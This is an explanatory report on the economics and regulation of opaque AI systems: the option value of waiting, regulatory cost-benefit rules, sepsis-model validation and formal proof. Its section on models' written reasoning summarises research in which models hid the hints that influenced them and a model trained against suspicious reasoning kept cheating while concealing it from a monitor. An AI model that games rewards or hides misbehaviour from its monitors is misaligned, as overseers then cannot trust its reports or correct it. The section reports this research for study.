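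But the duty can also discourage lenders from adopting a better model. If producing reliable explanations costs 100,000 a year, the invented lender with 100,000 applicants still gains about 710,000 a year from XGBoost. A lender with 10,000 applicants would gain only 81,000 before that cost, so it would keep its old model. The duty therefore burdens small lenders and their customers most. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar case in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*. She argued that supervision shouldn't hinder banks' use of AI, because AI can bring more people into the financial system.

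If the invented lender gave up XGBoost because it couldn't explain the model, about 2,530 people a year who would have repaid would go without a loan, but all 34,820 people rejected by the old model would get a reliable reason. Counting only these two effects, applicants would benefit overall if a reliable reason is worth more than about 7% of what a loan is worth to a borrower. That seems plausible for someone who can correct an error or pay off a debt, but much less so for someone who learns only that their income is too low.

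Economic models of mandatory explanations have produced mixed results. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that compete for customers with different preferences. They find that requiring full explanations can be redundant and can leave both firms and customers worse off. This is a useful warning about markets where customers choose freely between sellers, but it is less relevant to an applicant with poor credit, who may have only one willing lender.

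Another objection is that applicants will use explanations to game the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) find in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* that a firm can often gain by revealing how its algorithm works, because people then work on the qualities it rewards. Users don't always benefit. Whether disclosure helps a lender depends largely on whether the model rewards habits that make people safer borrowers, such as paying off their cards.

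In the running example, an owner who bears 40% of the loss gains 4.6 million by skipping the study. If the law required a true account of how the system works, and the owner expected more than 4.6 million in penalties for adopting without one, it would do the study first, and the owner and outsiders would be better off overall. But if a post-hoc explanation costing 100,000 satisfied the regulator, the owner would buy that and adopt at once. This suggests that a duty to explain changes the owner's decision only if somebody checks whether the explanation is true.

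The same duty does harm where flaws are rare. If the chance of a flaw is 3% instead of 10%, adopting at once is worth 41 million to everyone combined, while studying first is worth 36.2 million. A law that forced every owner to study first would waste 4.8 million each time. This favours stricter duties for systems that are more likely to be flawed or can do more damage, which is roughly the aim of the AI Act and the OCC's framework. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's targeted summaries suggest a cheaper way to address some flaws, since a regulator worried about a specific fault may be able to correct it without anyone explaining the whole model.

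## How do governments count the value of waiting?

A law that makes every owner study its system first can help or harm society, depending on how common flaws are. Governments usually weigh these gains and losses in a regulatory cost-benefit analysis. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, American agencies have had to prepare one for their major rules since 1993. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how in Circular A-4.

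### Building the analysis

The 2023 revision of OMB's *Circular No. A-4*, which the White House has since withdrawn, sets out the steps most clearly. An agency first explains why a rule might be necessary. It then describes the baseline, or what would happen without the rule, and chooses several alternatives to compare with it. Finally, it estimates the benefits and costs of each alternative and summarises the results.

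Suppose an agency is considering rules for owners who each bear 40% of the loss from a flaw. The reason for a rule is that the rest of the loss falls on others. In the baseline, with no rule, these owners adopt their systems at once. The table shows the total effect of each of three possible rules on everyone, including the owners, in millions per owner.

| Rule | Savings lost and study costs | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit | Benefit per 1 of cost |
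|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study for a year before use | 14.2 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 1.69 |
| Pilot on a tenth of the business for a year | 12.2 | 21.6 | 9.4 | 1.77 |
| Ban the system | 50.0 | 30.0 | −20.0 | 0.60 |

The pilot has the higher benefit-cost ratio, but the study has the larger net benefit. This is why OMB warned agencies not to choose by the ratio.

The baseline, meaning what owners would do without the rule, matters as much as the estimates. Owners who bear 70% of the loss would study their systems anyway, so the agency should credit the first rule with no benefit in their case. OMB also suggested that agencies look for "switch points", the values at which the best choice changes. For the first rule, one switch point is a 5.3% chance of a flaw.

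Some effects are hard to value in money, such as the frustration of an applicant who never learns why a bank refused a loan. The US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to describe such effects in words when they are important, and cautioned that the option with the largest net monetary benefit may then not be the best.

### Two versions of the American guidance

In the first version of Circular A-4, issued in 2003, OMB told agencies that lacked data to consider putting off the decision as a separate alternative. If time or research would reduce the uncertainty and acting now involved unrecoverable costs, the agency was to count the option value of waiting as a cost of acting now. The agency also had to examine any harm the delay would do to health, safety or the environment. If the uncertainty could change the result and the agency still wanted to go ahead, OMB expected it to explain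 why more research wasn't worth the cost.

OMB was more reserved in the 2023 revision. It said that real options analysis "may be useful", particularly when irreversibility matters, as with an endangered species, or when the timing of economic developments is central. It warned that postponing a rule can be especially damaging when the rule protects people from irreversible harm. It also suggested that an agency could collect the missing data as part of regulating. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reports that a new passage encouraged agencies to test possible rules in pilot projects.

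An agency that followed the 2003 text would therefore be more inclined to learn before regulating, while one that followed the 2023 text might regulate on a small scale and learn from the results. These approaches correspond to learning by study and learning by deployment. The texts differ only in emphasis, though, since both let agencies decide whether to calculate an option value at all. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the 2023 draft, argued that OMB was applying the method too narrowly.

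The two versions also differ on how much a distant loss counts. In 2003 OMB told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, and in 2023 it lowered the standard rate to 2%. A loss of $1 million in 30 years counts as about $131,000 today at 7%, $412,000 at 3% and $552,000 at 2%. A rule against a slow, lasting harm therefore looks better under the 2023 version, even if the estimated harm is the same.

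### What applies now

The 2003 text is back in force. President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so in February (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues that the 2003 text needed updating, with some caveats about how OMB did it. But the 2003 text is more explicit than the revision about the value of delay.

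The same executive order makes the analysis less important. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the costs it removes must offset the costs it adds. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this in effect replaces the cost-benefit test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. If lost savings count as a cost, an agency that wanted to require a year's study would have to find 14.2 million in offsetting cost cuts per owner, and the 24 million in avoided harm wouldn't count toward that total.

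According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), a White House memo of October 2025 shortened the review of deregulatory actions, such as repeals, from 90 days to 28. The limit is 14 days if the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face. The memo also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies needn't quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Officials now have more reason to count the value of waiting against a new rule than against a repeal, even though a repeal can also have irreversible effects and an agency might learn something by postponing it.

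This guidance covers how agencies assess their rules. It doesn't apply to a bank's own decisions, so a bank can adopt an opaque model without calculating the value of waiting.

### The British approach

British officials appraise public spending and policy using the Treasury's *Green Book*, which covers real options in its advice on uncertainty. British guidance on adapting to climate change applies the idea to flood defences, where the option is often a feature of the project that the government can buy without postponing anything.

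Take a town that may or may not need a high sea wall in 20 years, with equal chances. A high wall costs 100 million today. An ordinary low wall costs 60 million, but if the sea rises, the town will have to replace it with a high one. A low wall on wider foundations costs 70 million, and the town can raise it later for another 40 million. Ignoring discounting, the average costs are

High wall now: 100

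Ordinary low wall: 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 110

Low wall on wider foundations: 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 90

The wider foundations add 10 million to the price of a low wall but save 30 million on average later. An official who compared only today's building costs would have chosen the ordinary wall, which ends up the most expensive of the three. A bank that keeps its old credit model in working order is buying the same kind of option.

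### Oil that can wait

An American court has considered whether a government must put a figure on the value of waiting. Every five years the Department of the Interior draws up a schedule for leasing areas of the seabed to oil and gas companies. The schedule for 2012 to 2017 included 15 possible lease sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon nonprofit, challenged the schedule, partly because Interior had not calculated what it might gain by leasing later, when it would know more.

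Michael Livermore, the lawyer who argued the nonprofit's case, had been making this argument for some time. His *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013) contends that officials often treat drilling as a now-or-never choice, although the oil will still be there next year. *The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2012) puts the possible cost to the public of ignoring option value in offshore leasing at hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that waiting is worth most for the riskiest methods, such as deepwater drilling, because companies have less experience with them and so more to learn.

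In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit agreed that delaying drilling has a "tangible present economic benefit", because drilling may become cheaper and safer, and scientists may learn more about the damage it does. But the court also held that the Interior Department could describe this benefit in words instead of calculating it.

The nonprofit had a reasonable legal argument, because the leasing law requires Interior to consider timing and earlier rulings had required it to quantify costs where it could. The court answered that nobody had an established method for quantifying this cost. To price the delay, Interior would have had to forecast decades of progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and value harms that nobody had yet discovered. It would also have needed a great deal of data, and the court quoted Livermore's own article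 on this point. The nonprofit conceded that the oil industry had no settled practice of pricing environmental information and that Interior had never tried to price it.

The court called its holding narrow. It said that if a method had been well established, Interior might have acted irrationally by ignoring it. One of the three judges dissented, but only because he thought the nonprofit had no right to sue. In The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*, Livermore, the losing side's lawyer, describes the decision as a rejection of the now-or-never fallacy. His reading is generous, but the opinion's account of option value supports it.

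Interior had considered the value of waiting without putting a dollar value on it. It scheduled two Alaskan sales, in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, late so that it could gather more information first. Interior cancelled both in October 2015, after Shell gave up exploring in the Chukchi Sea.

The case also shows why an agency has to ask what people will use while they wait. Interior reasoned that if it leased less of the seabed, Americans would burn more oil from tankers and more gas from wells on land, which could pollute the air closer to where people live. It counted this pollution as a harm of not drilling, and the court upheld the method. For a credit model, the equivalent is the harm to borrowers who are wrongly rejected while the old model stays in use.

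The value of waiting is in one respect easier to estimate for an opaque AI system than for an oilfield, because the information comes from a study with a known length and cost. Interior was waiting for whatever new information might emerge. The calculation for the running example needs only six numbers, and an agency could estimate some of them from past reviews of similar systems.

American courts have become stricter with agencies since 2015. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, argue that this will push agencies further towards weighing costs against benefits, and list rules that courts have struck down because agencies failed to weigh them. Both worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, and they acknowledge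 that this may bias them. The ruling on option value in *Jewell* rested mainly on Interior's freedom to choose its methods, so it may well survive. But companies could use the same argument against regulation, challenging an AI rule because the agency had ignored the value of waiting for better evidence.

### Rules for AI: costs in figures, benefits in words

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. Together that is 5% to 9% of the price. An organisation using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

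These averages don't show a large fixed cost. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A large supplier can spread that over many products, but for a start-up with one product it could exceed the price of a sale. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, used the Commission's material to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that this was far too high, partly because many companies already did some of the required work.

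The Commission described the main benefits, such as fewer injuries, fewer violations of people's rights and more trust in AI, but didn't express them in money. It could still have worked out how large they needed to be to match the costs. The top of the range for a supplier's costs is €14,500 per system. The benefits would cover that if the rules prevented a loss of €1.45 million in one system out of every 100. OMB calls this a threshold analysis and suggests it when an agency can't price an important effect.

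In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated the costs and benefits of a package of rules covering cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It expected the whole package to cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It put the benefits at $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036, but counted only the reduction in cybercrime. It gave no figure for the benefits of fairer or better-explained decisions, so the totals don't show whether the rules on automated decisions would pay for themselves.

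After businesses objected, the agency narrowed the rules in 2025. Its staff estimated that the first-year cost of the part on automated decisions would fall from $834 million to $143 million, a saving of $691 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The people who lost protection were worse off, but the agency had never put a dollar value on that protection, so it could not subtract their loss from the saving.

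For similar reasons, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the EU's rules on high-risk AI. Technical standards were late, and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and some would have paid for work they later had to redo. This is a sound option-value argument, since the missing information was on its way and the spending would have been hard to recover. But the Commission did not compare the savings with an estimate of the harm that unregulated systems might do during the 16 extra months. The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay because AI was changing so quickly.

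### Delay the law or delay the AI?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses real options to argue against passing AI laws now. Rinehart answers the common worry that technology is moving faster than the law by arguing that a legislature can always act later, when it knows which problems are real, and that a law passed today uses up part of that flexibility. On this view, an assessment of a new law should account for the value of the option it gives up.

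Rinehart's answer to critics who think the risks are too great to wait is that governments already have powers over AI, including consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents. This answer is stronger in lending, where firms already have legal duties when they use models, than in industries with few such duties. The number of documents also doesn't show that any of them would expose a hidden flaw. Rinehart also argues that detecting threats to human existence matters more than preventing them, which can be true only if somebody can still act after detecting the danger.

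Rinehart admits that waiting to legislate has a downside for companies, because they don't know what the law will eventually require. According to the theory of investment under uncertainty, some of them will postpone their AI projects, so delaying a law can also delay the use of AI.

The same theory supports postponing AI use when its harms are uncertain and hard to undo. So the argument depends on which delay is easier to reverse, and either answer is defensible.

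One answer is that a delay in using AI is easier to reverse than a delay in regulating it. A bank that waits can still adopt a model later, but it can't undo the losses from a flawed model it has already used. Delaying a law gives AI systems time to spread, and they may be hard to remove. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its developer changes its design significantly. Each month of postponement therefore adds systems that the law may not cover for years.

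The other answer is that delaying a law is easier to reverse than passing one. A legislature can pass the law next year instead, but companies can't recover what they spent complying with a law that turns out to be useless. The products that companies never built because of the law are also hard to count, so the evidence for repeal may never appear. A hasty rule can also weaken the regulator. Graham and Noe warn that agencies that stretch their powers risk having courts or Congress reduce their authority for the long term. Delaying the use of AI can do lasting harm too.

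The value of a law that makes owners study a system before adopting it depends heavily on how quickly the legislature can repeal it. Suppose 100 owners a year, for five years, acquire systems like the one in the running example and adopt them at once unless such a law applies. The share of flawed systems is equally likely to be 10% or 3%, and a year's experience will show which. The law gains 980 million a year if the share is 10% and loses about 480 million a year if it is 3%.

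| Policy | Average gain over five years (millions) |
|---|---|
| Pass the law now and never repeal it | 1,250 |
| Wait a year, then pass it only if flaws are common | 1,960 |
| Pass it now, and repeal it after a year if flaws are rare | 2,210 |

Rinehart's argument holds if the law is permanent, because waiting is then worth 710 million more than acting. But if legislators can repeal the law within about two years of passing it, passing it now is better. If they would need another year to pass a law after the evidence came in, waiting would be worth only 1,470 million, and passing the law now would be better even if repeal took four years. Waiting would be better, however, if companies had to spend more than about 500 million preparing for the law and couldn't recover that money when the law was repealed after a year.

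Governments differ in how quickly they reverse themselves. OMB's 2023 revision lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI before they had taken effect. Other laws stay in force for decades because nobody has a strong enough reason to repeal them. An expiry date makes a law easier to end, but companies may then hesitate to invest in complying with it.

The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive with or without a law. A law that required studies would produce 100 of them in the first year, and if regulators could see the results, they would soon know roughly how common flaws were. Without the law, they would have to learn from losses, and some flaws can go years without causing a loss that anyone notices. An outright ban would produce neither studies nor losses, so legislators who relied on experience to decide when to lift it could wait indefinitely.

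## What can stand in for understanding?

Regulators routinely approve medicines that nobody can explain. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown, according to its American packaging. Doctors prescribe it because trials found that it worked and had tolerable side effects. An organisation that can't explain an AI output can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on an explanation, and it can limit its losses or insure against them in case that evidence is misleading.

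### Trials

Medicine is a weaker precedent for opaque AI than people sometimes suggest, because researchers can give some account of how most drugs work. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) reports that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism.

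In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or an older one. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the drug. A bank could likewise randomly assign loan applicants to its old and new models. If unemployment rose during the trial, it would affect both groups, so the bank wouldn't mistake a change in the economy for a difference between the models.

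Such a trial needs a lot of people. If the invented lender split its 100,000 applicants in half, it could expect about 248 defaults on 32,590 loans approved by the old model and 225 on 33,830 approved by the new one. With so few defaults, the better model would have about a one-in-15 chance of showing the higher default rate through bad luck. Half the applicants would also still be subject to the old model's mistakes during the trial.

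A trial can also be too short to reveal a harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Yet Vioxx also supports the case for trials, because the drug reached the market even though chemists knew its main mechanism, having designed it to block a particular enzyme.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that nobody has explained. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* quotes him as saying that people incur this debt when they use a discovery at once and assume that somebody will work out the mechanism later. The explanation sometimes comes soon, but for aspirin it took most of a century. Zittrain accepts that it would be silly to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how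 it works. He worries that unexplained systems will accumulate and affect one another in ways that no test of a single system could reveal.

Even simple programs can interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of a rival's price, and the rival's program set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $1.7 million in about six weeks.

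Testing every combination of opaque systems soon becomes impossible. An organisation with 20 of them has 190 pairs to test and more than a million combinations in all. Doctors face the same problem with drugs, and they discover many harmful interactions only after patients have started taking the drugs together. Zittrain recommends keeping a record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones to explain first. Such a record is cheap, and a bank could at least use it to see which of its systems feed into each other.

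People who defend using unexplained AI outputs usually point out that medicine has long benefited from drugs nobody could explain. The Algorithmic Bridge calls the medical examples welcome precedents, but calls the resemblance odd, since people build AI systems and only discover how bodies react to drugs. A more practical difference is that a drug trial stays valid for longer than a trial of a model. A pill will contain the same compound next year, and a patient's liver doesn't behave differently because a regulator has approved the pill. But a supplier can replace a bank's model overnight, and borrowers can learn how to score well on it, so the bank has to repeat the trial.

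### Outside testing

A model's developer usually tests it first, and may define success in a way that favors the model. An outsider can test it using a different definition and different data. Hospitals learned how much this matters from a program that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs.

Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was mathematically simple, a form of logistic regression, but hospitals could not easily judge it because it was proprietary.

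Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the scores the model had given 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays with which patients developed sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the stays to between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC, the ranking measure that FinRegLab used for credit models, was 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

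Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes the researcher's objection that Epic had relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. A hospital with only Epic's figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the definition behind it.

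*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other outside tests of the same model, with AUCs from 47% (slightly worse than guessing) to 83%. A single outside test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work at another hospital.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses gradient boosting and can adjust to each hospital's past patients. It is harder to understand than the first but predicts better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently on the same patients.

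| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 63% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 65% to 84% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second | 82% to 92% |

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospitals had to set the alert at between 14 and 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many more patients than it expected. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients whom the second version flagged later developed sepsis, though that was about twice the share for the first version.

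The AUC also leaves out patients the model couldn't assess. In the first hour of a visit, the second version needs a blood count to give a reliable score, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them. If these patients are counted as missed, the alert would have caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

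When doctors are already using a model, its alerts can also affect the evidence used to test it. An alert may lead a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which researchers count as part of the evidence that the patient had sepsis. The model can then look right partly because it raised the alert. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis diagnoses after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

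Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by testing the second version on live data before any doctor could see its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 visits, and the computer stored the results. Patients were no worse off than before, but the hospitals went without any benefit the alerts might have brought.

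The AUC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Even the 89% overstates the model's performance. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 89% to 75%. It also fell to 75% when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common check for sepsis, which means the model does best once the doctor already suspects a problem.

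An examiner who understood the first version might have spotted a similar weakness without any patient data. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for its poor results.

The value of outside testing also depends on people acting on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had the second. In one survey, 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients (Nong and colleagues, 2025, cited by Wong and colleagues). Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the second version saves lives.

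### Formal proof

*Formal verification* covers every possible case, while even a large test covers only the cases somebody tried. Somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and a mathematical proof then establishes that the program always does it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step of the proof.

Testing falls far short of proof. A program that reads just ten bytes, about the length of a phone number, has more than 10^24 possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

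Until recently, proof took too much work for almost everybody. The best-known example is seL4, the small central program of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has changed this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times as many as for seL4.

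Nobody will ever read 180 million lines of proof, so the proofs are themselves opaque, but here that hardly matters. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI system can write nonsense without doing any damage, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the system try again. The checker is small enough for experts to verify, and it is the only program they have to understand, however many proofs it checks.

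The weak point is the specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They establish that each program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could meet all these conditions and still return the wrong answer. The seL4 proof went further and established that the code does what its specification requires, so the two projects' costs aren't directly comparable.

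Proving the software correct would not have prevented some of the failures described earlier. Michigan's fraud detector could have followed its rules perfectly and still treated honest mistakes as fraud, because the rules themselves did. A proof that Knight Capital's new trading software was correct would not have covered the server that was still running the old code.

A bank could prove something useful about a credit model, such as that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, but it can't prove that approved applicants will repay, because repayment depends on events outside the program. Formal proof is therefore most useful for software, where many of the worst flaws are errors that people can define exactly.

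For flaws of that kind, much of the benefit of a proof is its speed. Suppose the running example's flaw were a security hole, and a proof took one month and caught 80% of such flaws, the same share as the year-long study. The owner would lose only about 0.8 million in savings while waiting. Adopting after the proof would be worth 39.2 million, less the price of the proof, compared with 29.8 million for adopting after the study. The owner could pay more than 9 million for the proof and still come out ahead.

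### Monitoring and human review

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, so companies rely on people to check it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review that code. The AI-written share was 25% in October 2024. In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

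The two figures are compatible, because a person can direct a change without writing it. But the 88% doesn't measure understanding. A developer can steer a change by telling an AI agent what to build, running the tests and approving the result, without understanding how the code works.

A careful reviewer finds problems that automated tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed an automated test. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes. Some of their objections were about quality or style rather than faults, and the changes came from AI systems of 2024 and 2025, which today's systems easily surpass.

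Many reviews never happen. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in such findings, but they resemble EY's, in which people bypassed AI rules to meet deadlines.

Review gets harder as output grows. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 changes a week, and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change and catch 70% of the flaws, so six get through. Now suppose the agents write 4,000 changes a week, with 80 flaws, and the same reviewers have less than four minutes for each change. If they catch only 30% of the flaws, 56 get through, more than nine times as many.

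The reviewers could instead give 15 minutes to the quarter of the changes they judge riskiest and approve the rest without review. If that quarter contains 80% of the flaws, they will catch about 45 of the 80. If nobody can tell which changes are risky, the quarter they pick will contain only a quarter of the flaws, and they will catch 14, fewer than if they had skimmed everything. So reviewers who are short of time need to know roughly where a system fails, which is part of understanding it.

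This is the shortage of checkers that Catalini, Hui and Wu predict, and it extends beyond software. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

People who review a system's decisions one at a time also get bored. A hospital using the second version of Epic's sepsis model to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours would get 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours cuts the number considerably, but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. A nurse who has checked 20 patients without sepsis may well look less closely at the next one.

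Monitoring checks results as a whole. A bank can track missed payments each month and switch off its lending model if they pass a limit. This is cheap, and it can be enough if the bank can stop a flawed system early. But monitoring can't guarantee in advance that a system will work, and it misses flaws that don't show up in the results.

### The model's own explanation

Unlike a set of decision trees, a language model can give reasons for its answers in plain English. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If that working were a true record of what produced the answer, anyone could read it and much of the opacity would disappear.

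Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning typically argued for the new answer on other grounds.

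In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn points by picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this in more than 99% of cases. In most of the settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

A model can explain its own work wrongly without anything like concealment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, from different examples.

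Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without several steps of working, and the models almost always wrote those steps down. A reader can therefore trust a model's working on a long calculation more than its reasons for a quick judgement. Approving or refusing a loan may be closer to a quick judgement.

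Evidence also suggests that models are bad at disguising their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them about 3% of the time, compared with 62% for similar instructions about its final answers. This makes deliberate deception in the reasoning less likely, at least for such models, but an explanation can be wrong without being deceptive.

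Developers can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a second AI system caught 95% of a model's cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Buyers usually can't find out whether a supplier has trained its model this way.

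One reassuring explanation gives a bank very little evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a language model improperly uses applicants' postcodes, and that if it does, its explanations mention the postcode 25% of the time. One explanation that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to 7.7%. Ten such explanations would lower it to 0.6% if each were an independent test. But if the model has learned never to write about postcodes, reading more explanations wouldn't help. The bank would learn more by submitting the same application with two different postcodes and comparing the decisions, as the Anthropic researchers did with their hints.

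### Insurance

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known payment and guarantees money, up to the policy's limit, for people the system hurts. It doesn't make the system more reliable, but its price can affect whether owners study their systems first.

In the running example, an insurer that covered the whole 300 million and made no profit would charge 30 million for a system that nobody had studied and about 6.5 million for one that had passed the study. An owner who had to buy this insurance would gain 20 million by adopting at once and 29.8 million by studying first, so they would study first even if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

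Suppose the insurer couldn't tell the two kinds of system apart and charged 30 million for either. Adopting at once would still be worth 20 million, but studying first would be worth only 8.2 million, so the owner would skip the study. Insurance would then fail to replace understanding and would also remove the owner's reason to look for flaws. An insurer therefore needs some other evidence about the system before it can set a sensible price.

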